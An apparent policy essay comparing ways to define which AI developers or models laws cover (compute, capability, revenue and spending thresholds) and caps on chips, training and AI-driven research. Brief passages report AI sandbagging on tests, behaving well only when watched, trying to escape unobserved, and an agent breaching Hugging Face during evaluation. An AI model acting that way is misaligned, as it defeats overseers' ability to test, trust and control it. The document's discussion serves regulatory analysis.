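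The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by the AI Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments do not have to approve the change, but either can block it within three months. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to stop large training runs, and they favour this kind of delegated power because training methods change quickly. They suggest that an expert panel adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. The panel could therefore act only after somebody had trained such a model. They also recommend a large safety margin while capability tests remain imprecise.

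Statistical monitoring could prompt such a review. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. That rate is tolerable for prompting a review, but too high for changing a legal duty automatically.

In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links the review to a concern that the law will cover more developers as computing improves. The department may therefore face pressure to recommend a higher threshold even as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

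Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, the secretary of energy could propose a replacement for the bill's 10²⁶ compute threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would ban developers from releasing a covered model unless they complied with a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. There is a good case for elected politicians to decide who faces penalties that large. However, at *g* = 3, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 2,200-fold over the programme's seven years. If Congress never agreed on a new threshold, the programme could miss most of the models it was meant to test.

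Developers have reason to distrust the quicker ways of updating the threshold. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi recounts that an early critic of the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2026, called it an awful bill because the regulator could move its thresholds. A legislature could reduce that fear by letting the regulator change the threshold by up to, say, a factor of ten and keeping larger changes for itself.

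A threshold set relative to the current frontier adjusts without anyone having to decide to update it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the 10²⁶ threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. Epoch AI already uses a relative definition in its database, which counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

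That works well for research but would cause trouble as law. A developer would have to know its competitors' compute, which they often keep secret. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates may be wrong by a factor of three, and its speculative ones by a factor of thirty. A company could also release several very large models and push a smaller rival out of the top ten, which would free the rival from scrutiny without making its model any safer.

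A threshold set as a percentage of the largest known run would be harder to manipulate in this way. Ten per cent of Grok 4's compute, for example, is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the regulator published the figure each January, developers would at least know the threshold for the coming year. But if one company trained a huge model, the threshold would still rise the following year and exempt other developers.

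| Method | Speed | Certainty for developers | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated act (EU) | Months | The number can change between a developer's projects | Parliament or the governments can block a change |
| Yearly review (California) | A year or more | High, with public warning of changes | The legislature decides |
| Joint resolution (Hawley-Blumenthal bill) | Possibly years | Very high | Both houses of Congress must agree, and normally the president |
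| Line relative to the frontier | Automatic | Low, unless the regulator publishes a fixed figure | The largest developers' choices move the line |

The EU's method seems the best of these for a duty to notify and test, because a mistake does developers relatively little harm and the Commission can correct it. The case for a vote by elected politicians is much stronger when a rule could stop a training run.

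### Hooker's criticism and the evidence since

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who in 2024 led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in such rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her essay. She argues that compute is a poor guide to capability because better data, fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without much more compute. She also argues that capability is a poor guide to risk, which depends on the training data, the safety work and where people use the model as well. A fixed threshold could therefore burden harmless large models, miss dangerous small ones and encourage developers to keep their models below it.

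Some of the primer's examples are weaker than they look. The primer notes that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. But thresholds count compute, and Falcon used only roughly five times as much, because Meta trained the smaller model on about four times as much data. The primer also suggests that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds of the time. That was probably true of the 10²⁶ threshold, but by Epoch AI's estimates GPT-4 had passed the EU's threshold in 2023.

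Transformer replies that compute should serve only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also argue. Without that filter, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Hooker's critics and Cohere hold fairly similar views here, because the primer recommends "dynamic" thresholds and additional measures rather than static ones.

Evidence since 2025 has strengthened Hooker's first point. Transformer gave a line between GPT-4's compute and the amount then expected for GPT-5 as an example of a sensible filter. GPT-5 needed far less pre-training than expected, so a line near the top of that range would not have covered it. Anthropic's disclosure is more serious for the American laws, because some of the most capable models of 2026 probably fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

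There is less evidence that AI developers deliberately stay below compute thresholds. Anthropic said many of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas bunching would put models just below that threshold. Outsiders would struggle to detect bunching. When Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, far too imprecise to reveal adjustments as small as those in merger deals.

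The case for using a compute threshold as a filter has held up better than the case for any particular number. Ho and colleagues still find that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, and testing every model would still be wasteful. But the threshold has to be well below the compute used to train the models that regulators most want to examine. The EU's threshold would cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the state thresholds would not, even if it were the most capable model in the world.

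## Thresholds based on capability, revenue or spending

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. A regulator could instead test the model itself, or look at how much its developer earns or spends. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four types and compare them by when the figure each type relies on first exists, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The table adapts their comparison.

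| What the threshold measures | Example | When the figure exists | Can outsiders check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Employees, revenue | Before training | Usually, from accounts |
| The cost of training | Compute, dollars | Before training, as an estimate | Only with access to computing records |
| The model | Test scores | After training | Yes, if they can run the model |
| The model's impact | Number of users | After release | Partly, and the developer may not know either |

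A law can require less of developers if they find out late that it covers them. For example, a developer can't follow rules on training data if it learns only after release that they apply to it. Without outside checks, companies may also decide that a law does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that left this decision to companies, many of which did nothing as a result.

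### Drawing a line from test results

The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to consider test results when it designates a model below the compute threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost and energy use of training, the results of capability tests and the model's reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The annex sets no threshold score for the tests, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether a given result will lead to designation.

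Developers' own safety frameworks come closer to defining a threshold. In them, a company names dangerous capabilities and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Someone still has to turn that description into a test and a score, usually the company's own staff. Bommasani and colleagues think the frameworks could form the basis of an industry standard, ideally with outside auditors applying the same thresholds to every company.

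A single number would be easier to write into law. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

*P*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

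For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. A legal threshold of eight hours would have fallen well inside that interval. Models have improved a lot since then, and testers learn less from a set of tasks once models can solve nearly all of them. A horizon based on software tasks is also a poor measure of ability in biology.

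Regulators could compare models with each other instead of choosing a score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition updates automatically but, like a rising compute threshold, it would stop covering a dangerous model once the best models were more than a year ahead of it.

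### Why tests come late and can read low

A capability threshold works better as a condition for release than for training, because test results come only after training. However, developers often use models internally before release, and even testing carries some risk. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

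Results also depend on how hard the testers try. They can give a model more time to reason, better instructions, extra tools or more attempts. A model that solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts, and one success is enough for an attacker who can recognise it. A developer that faces months of delay after a high score has little reason to test this thoroughly, so a law would need to specify the tools and computing budget for the test, or have someone else run it.

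A model may also recognise a test and fail a dangerous task on purpose, or behave well only while someone is watching. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a 2026 post from the Canary Institute, describes a similar problem with incident reports. A developer under pressure to report fewer escapes might train its models to stop trying to escape, or might accidentally train them to try only when nobody is looking. Outsiders would see the same drop in reports either way. Testers can train a copy of the model on the test tasks to bring out hidden skills, but this takes more work and may not always succeed.

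### How much margin to leave

A regulator can allow for random error with a guard band, which is a margin below the line where review already applies. Let *m* be the measured score, *s* its standard error (roughly how far such estimates tend to miss) and *L* the line. The regulator reviews the model if

*m* + *k* × *s* ≥ *L*

A larger *k* catches more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. For time horizons, it makes sense to count in doublings because the errors are closer to multiples than to fixed numbers of hours. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings.

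Suppose the line is a time horizon of 16 hours and the standard error is one doubling. Developers submit 100 models. Ten have a true horizon of exactly 16 hours and need review, and the other 90 have a true horizon of 4 hours and do not. If the errors follow a bell curve, the regulator can expect these results:

| *k* | Review starts at | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Needless reviews, out of 90 |
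| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 hours | 5.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 hours | 1.6 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 0.2 | 45 |

Raising *k* from 0 to 1 adds fewer than four needless reviews for each extra dangerous model found. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds about 23. The wider margin is therefore worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is at least 23 times as bad as a needless review. That is probably true if the review takes a week and the danger is a biological weapon, but it's less clear if the review delays every release by six months.

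Anthropic used a margin of this kind in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons.

A guard band does not correct for tests that consistently read too low. If weak testing halves every measured horizon, the dangerous models in the example will average 8 hours. A regulator using *k* = 1 will then miss half of them, as if it had left no margin.

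### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that governments regulate the largest AI developers as companies, much as they regulate banks, and use measures such as annual spending on AI research and development to decide which developers to cover. One reason they give is that developers keep training and modifying their models, so it can be hard to say which model a threshold applies to, while the company stays the same. They also argue that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally.

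Brundage and colleagues, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, make a similar case for auditing whole companies. They warn that tests of a single model can mislead because risk also depends on the surrounding software, the hardware and the company's decision-making. This is a good reason to examine the company as well as the model, but it does not show that size is the best way to decide which companies to examine.

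Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on general measures of company size. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that a small organisation can produce an influential and potentially risky model. Even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by number of employees, while the same measure would cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

The objection is weaker against a threshold based on AI spending, which excludes unrelated business such as a supermarket's grocery sales. But small developers could still fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $33 million in two years, even if chip prices stayed the same.

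Company figures have a big advantage for prior review because they exist before training starts. Total revenue is as robust a measure here as turnover is in merger control. Revenue from AI is easier to dispute, since a company that adds an AI assistant to its office software has to decide how much of the subscription price to count as AI revenue. AI spending raises similar questions about shared staff and data centres.

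### Who the laws and bills would cover

American proposals often combine a compute threshold with a cost or revenue test, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. California's SB 53 sets the revenue threshold for its heavier duties at $500 million, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this exemption the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion but apparently had no product to sell. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan dropped the revenue condition for basic duties when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

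The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates two higher tiers, which depend on both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The calculation includes affiliates and starts afresh on the first day of each month. Spending counts however the company's accountants classify it, and it includes money for security and safety tests. About five companies would be in the top tier, by the Canary Institute's estimate. (Read literally, the definition of an affiliate covers only control through an intermediary, so it seems to leave out a directly owned subsidiary. That is presumably a drafting mistake.)

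The loophole remains in the higher tiers, because a developer must exceed both figures. A laboratory with no revenue could spend $20 billion in three years and still have only the basic duties. It would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an annual auditor.

The regulator could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so the early critic whom thezvi mentioned had little reason to worry about a change. The Canary Institute, by contrast, wants a compute threshold that the regulator can lower. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill, so the final figures may differ.

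The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced in July, applies its thresholds to the system instead of the company. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new system has no revenue from the previous year, so even a very popular one could remain exempt for months. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others, while the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model.

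A limit in dollars also allows more computation as computing gets cheaper. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, $100 million pays for about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the price halved, the same amount would buy twice as much.

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*; Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). The company has since circulated a draft bill based on the framework. The framework's compute threshold is lower than the 10²⁶ FLOP in California's SB 53, which fits a concern Anthropic raised when it endorsed that bill. It called the California threshold an acceptable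 start but warned that it might not cover some powerful models.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework has no exemption threshold. Every AI company would need a federal charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would decide on the rest. The framework does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear which companies would need a charter. Valuation is also a poor measure for a private company, because it depends on what a few investors paid in the last funding round.

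| Law or proposal | Who it covers |
| --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties also require revenue above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations |
| Its "large" tier | As above, and revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion of AI spending, over 36 months |
| Its "very large" tier | As above, but with $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending |
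| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million the year before |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, and either over $500 million of AI revenue or over $1 billion of AI research spending a year |
| Jayapal's framework | All AI companies |

### Would Anthropic's line reach start-ups?

David Sacks, the former AI adviser, attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October over its 10²⁵ threshold, which he considers too low. He wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A month earlier, he had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier by any reasonable measure, and that their preferred evaluators should not police competitors behind it (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)).

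The June framework covers a developer only if it meets a company test as well as a compute threshold. Before Sacks's post, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez had told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching a $500 million revenue threshold. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill represents the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If the bill keeps the company test, an ordinary start-up could train a model well above 10²⁵ FLOP and remain outside the law.

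Sacks is right that a compute threshold alone will exclude fewer and fewer developers. Most exemptions would then depend on the revenue and spending figures. A company with $50 million of AI revenue that triples every year would pass $500 million after about two years, and by then few people would call it a start-up. The spending figure could bring a well-funded laboratory under the law much earlier, but that may be exactly the kind of developer the law is meant to cover.

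A stronger version of Sacks's objection is that a fixed $1 billion threshold will cover more companies each year if AI research keeps getting more expensive, and the draft gives regulators little power to adjust anything. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls its rule-making powers "almost nonexistent", in comments included in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, worries instead that this rigidity means only Congress could make the rules stronger. Letting the regulator adjust the dollar figures would help with Sacks's concern, and would do more for start-ups than a higher compute threshold.

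### Four difficult cases

Hypothetical cases show where each measure fails. A small firm uses an efficient method to train a model that is very good at hacking. A retailer with $50 billion of sales trains a harmless shopping assistant. A laboratory with no revenue releases an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that is also good at hacking. A biotechnology start-up trains a specialised model that could help design a dangerous virus.

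| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | AI spending a year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Dangerous in tests? | Revenue above $500 million? | AI spending above $1 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small firm | 3 × 10²⁴ | $30 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| Retailer | 3 × 10²⁵ | $1.2 billion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight laboratory | 2 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
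| Biology start-up | 2 × 10²⁴ | $50 million | No | Only if the tests cover biology | No | No |

A capability threshold correctly separates the models that should be exempt from those that should not, provided that someone runs the right test. But the regulator first has to decide whose models to test, and it has no obvious reason to choose a small firm's. Open-weight models also have to be tested before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

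Of these four, Anthropic's framework would cover only the retailer, whose model is harmless. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 would cover only the open-weight laboratory, and would impose only basic duties on it. The Kill Switch Act would cover none of them. These cases are deliberately awkward, and the largest developers would easily meet most of the company thresholds. Still, the framework's result shows that a revenue or spending test can exempt a dangerous model that meets the compute threshold.

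The FRONTIER Act also applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised model like the biology model could be exempt however much compute it used. President Biden's executive order dealt with this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A separate threshold seems sensible, because one general figure cannot suit models that need such different amounts of compute.

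### Combining tests with "and" or "or"

A law that applies only to developers who meet both of two tests covers fewer developers than either test alone, while one that applies to developers who meet at least one covers more. Suppose each test catches 80% of dangerous developers and wrongly includes 20% of harmless ones, and the tests make their mistakes independently. Requiring both tests would catch 64% of dangerous developers and include 4% of harmless ones, while requiring only one would catch 96% and include 36%.

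| Rule | Dangerous developers covered | Harmless developers covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either test alone | 80% | 20% |
| Both tests ("and") | 64% | 4% |
| At least one test ("or") | 96% | 36% |

Real tests are rarely independent. Compute, revenue and spending tend to rise together, and all three miss the small firm and the biology start-up. Adding a second money test with "or" therefore helps less than it appears to in the table. A capability test adds more because it fails for different reasons. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) likewise recommends compute as a first filter and sees capability tests as a promising addition.

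An "and" rule is also easier to avoid than an "or" rule, because a developer can escape it by staying below whichever threshold is easiest. A laboratory could stay out of the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers by giving its model away and keeping its revenue under $50 million, however much it spent. Under an "or" rule, it would also have to limit its spending, which would slow its research.

An "or" rule therefore suits light duties, such as a short notice before training, because including a harmless developer does little harm. An "and" rule, which covers fewer developers, makes more sense for expensive audits or a long wait for approval. Neither rule would cover the small firm before it trained its model, unless the thresholds were low enough to cover many harmless developers too. To cover that firm, a regulator needs the power to designate a model that is below every threshold, as the European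 Commission can, and a way to find out that the model exists.

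## Caps on total compute and on the pace of AI development

The thresholds above determine which models or developers a law covers, but they don't limit how much a developer may do in a year. The US government has written such limits for AI chips. Legislators, researchers and the head of one AI company now propose limits on training, the use of AI to build AI, or how fast models may improve.

### Quotas for chips

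In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to most of the world. The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its higher 8-bit speed gives the same TPP, so a seller cannot lower the figure by quoting a different precision.

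Buyers based in the United States and 18 allied countries were exempt from most of the limits, while those in China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Three main limits applied to everyone else.

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One buyer under the low-volume exception, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
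| One approved data-centre company in one country, over two years | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A buyer under the first limit needed no licence. The Commerce Department could easily track how much of each country's quota had been used, because it issued the licences. Low-volume orders were harder to add up, since a buyer could order from several sellers and each seller knew only its own shipments.

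Low-volume orders did not count towards the country's quota either. Ten buyers that each ordered 1,700 chips a year would have received 51,000 in three years, slightly more than the whole quota. At 40% utilisation, the 1,700 H100s in even a single order would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, twice the EU's threshold. The limit applied per calendar year, so a buyer could have received 3,400 chips within a few weeks around 1 January.

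In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The quotas were never tested in practice, so nobody knows how many buyers would have split their orders.

In January 2026 the department introduced a different kind of cap when it agreed to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. One condition was that the total TPP of a chip model shipped to China could not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia sold 600,000 H200s in the United States, for example, it could sell 300,000 to China, with a combined TPP of about 4.7 billion, six times the old quota for a whole country.

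This limit rises with the seller's American sales, much as the Federal Reserve's twelve-month cap on bank purchases through its expedited route rises with the acquirer's assets. It protects American buyers from shortages better than it limits Chinese computing power, because strong American sales also raise the Chinese allowance. It applies to the seller's total sales to China, so one Chinese company could still buy most of the chips. The seller has the figures for both American and Chinese sales, and the government has to check them.

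A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad, without any chip being exported to China. A US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a note that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement therefore depends on how much computing power certain customers receive, wherever the chips are. The data-centre operator is best placed to total this, but only for its own customers. A company that rents a fifth of what it needs from each of five operators will look like a small customer to each, unless someone combines their records and traces which customers belong to the same corporate group.

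Even counts of physical chips can be disputed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said he "counted every one" of the chips sent there, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him about this at a hearing in December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Members of both parties want stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

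### Treaty limits on training

Several proposed treaties would limit AI training directly, rather than indirectly through chip quotas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. These are the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a way to stop large training runs, discussed earlier, and three from 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

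| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Computing speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Computing speed regulated above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ | None given | None given | None given |
| Scher | 10²⁴ | 10²² (monitoring) | None given | 16 H100s |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

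The compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Two are set at 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the compute used in the largest publicly known training run, Grok 4's. Those two proposals would leave today's known models legal but require licences for many of them. The ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped GPT-4 in 2023. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴ FLOP and add a separate ban on using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however little compute they take.

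A cluster at Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s has the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would take 289 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so Aguirre's limits on speed and total compute are reasonably consistent. At Miotti's limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the same run would take almost eight years. Unless a developer could combine several clusters, that speed limit would constrain developers far more than the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP.

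Inspectors would have to find the chips before they could enforce these limits. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first as the limits get lower. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that stands out on a building of its size. One satellite-image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

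At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, 29 days to reach 10²⁵ and three days to reach 10²⁴, the strictest of the treaties' limits. A facility just small enough to escape satellite detection could therefore exceed that limit twice a week, and a developer with 1,000 chips could reach it in a month.

A strict treaty would thus depend mainly on records of who owns the chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors and only three make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, and they cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

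These estimates are rough. The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single open study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. The study also does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may well be the harder problem.

Most of these limits apply to a single training run or cluster, so they work more like thresholds than aggregate caps. The proposals by Al Ramiah and Scher come closer to aggregate caps because they would also limit chip production.

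### A yearly allowance for one developer

An invented example shows why a limit on each run may not be enough. A developer has 100,000 H100-class chips and runs them at 40% utilisation. In a day they perform

100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At that rate, the developer reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days and could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If a law required approval for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer could complete twelve runs of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, one after another, without needing approval. Together they would use 1.19 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 95% of the cluster's annual capacity.

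An aggregation rule would solve part of this problem. If the second run continued training the model from the first, California's definition would count the compute from both runs, which would put the model over the threshold. But the rule would not add together the compute for twelve models that the developer trained from scratch.

Suppose the law also capped exempt training at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in any twelve months. The developer could complete three runs in the first 87 days. A fourth run of the same size would bring the total to 3.96 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer would have to submit it for review or wait until the first run dropped out of the twelve-month window. A smaller fourth run could use only the remaining 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

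The cap would stop nine of the twelve runs from escaping review, but it would leave the developer with several ways around it.

| Activity | What a cap on exempt training would miss |
| --- | --- |
| Affiliates | Four subsidiaries with separate allowances could use 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP between them |
| Distilled models | At 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the allowance covers 78 small models that imitate a much larger one |
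| Experiments | If only finished models count, the other 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can go into research |
| Inference (running finished models) | The same 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can run AI agents that write code and design experiments |

A regulator would close the first gap by counting companies under common control as one, as the crowdfunding rules do. To close the second, it would have to count some of the larger model's compute again or test the small models.

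Excluding experiments and inference from the cap would leave three-quarters of what the cluster does uncounted, but including every operation would mostly measure how many customers the developer has, as with the yearly totals discussed earlier. The regulator probably needs a middle category that covers all compute used for research and development but not compute used to answer customers. The developer would have to sort its own records into these categories, and a chip counter could not check the result.

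A limit on computing speed could support the yearly cap, much as the limit on stock supports the yearly limit on uranium. At Miotti's 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 289 days at the same utilisation, which would give the regulator time to notice it. Our developer's cluster is ten times faster, and one ten times faster again would use up the whole 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP allowance in nine days.

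### California's proposal to cap AI research by AI

California's government has proposed a cap on part of that middle category. Its November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap how much computing power a company lets AIs use for AI research. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

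This aims at the right activity. In the example, the quarter of the cluster that AI agents used to design the next model would count towards California's cap but not towards a cap on training runs. Deciding what belongs in the total is difficult, though. If an AI agent uses 10²¹ FLOP to design an experiment that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to run, the total is about a thousand times larger if the experiment counts. If it does count, a developer might ask an engineer to approve each experiment and then argue that a human was in charge, so the experiment should be excluded.

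A fixed cap on compute would also become less restrictive over time. If running a model of a given ability becomes three times as efficient each year, the same allowance supports three times as much AI research work after one year and nine times as much after two.

The disclosure duty should probably come first, because nobody outside the companies has the figures needed to choose a sensible cap. Under a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, federal evaluators would collect similar information. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that they could ask developers to estimate how much development work their models complete without human review. Participation would be voluntary, so the companies with the most automated research could decline.

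UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out that California's recommendations are not binding. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the recommendations. Wiblin, who supports the plan and thinks it is urgent, expects California to act before Congress does because the state's governor and legislature broadly agree.

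### Limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act

The draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer progresses. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released the text for discussion on 2 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The agency could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

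A bound on capabilities addresses what people worry about, but test results come only after training. If a new model turned out to be too large a step in capabilities, the regulator could only stop the developer from using it.

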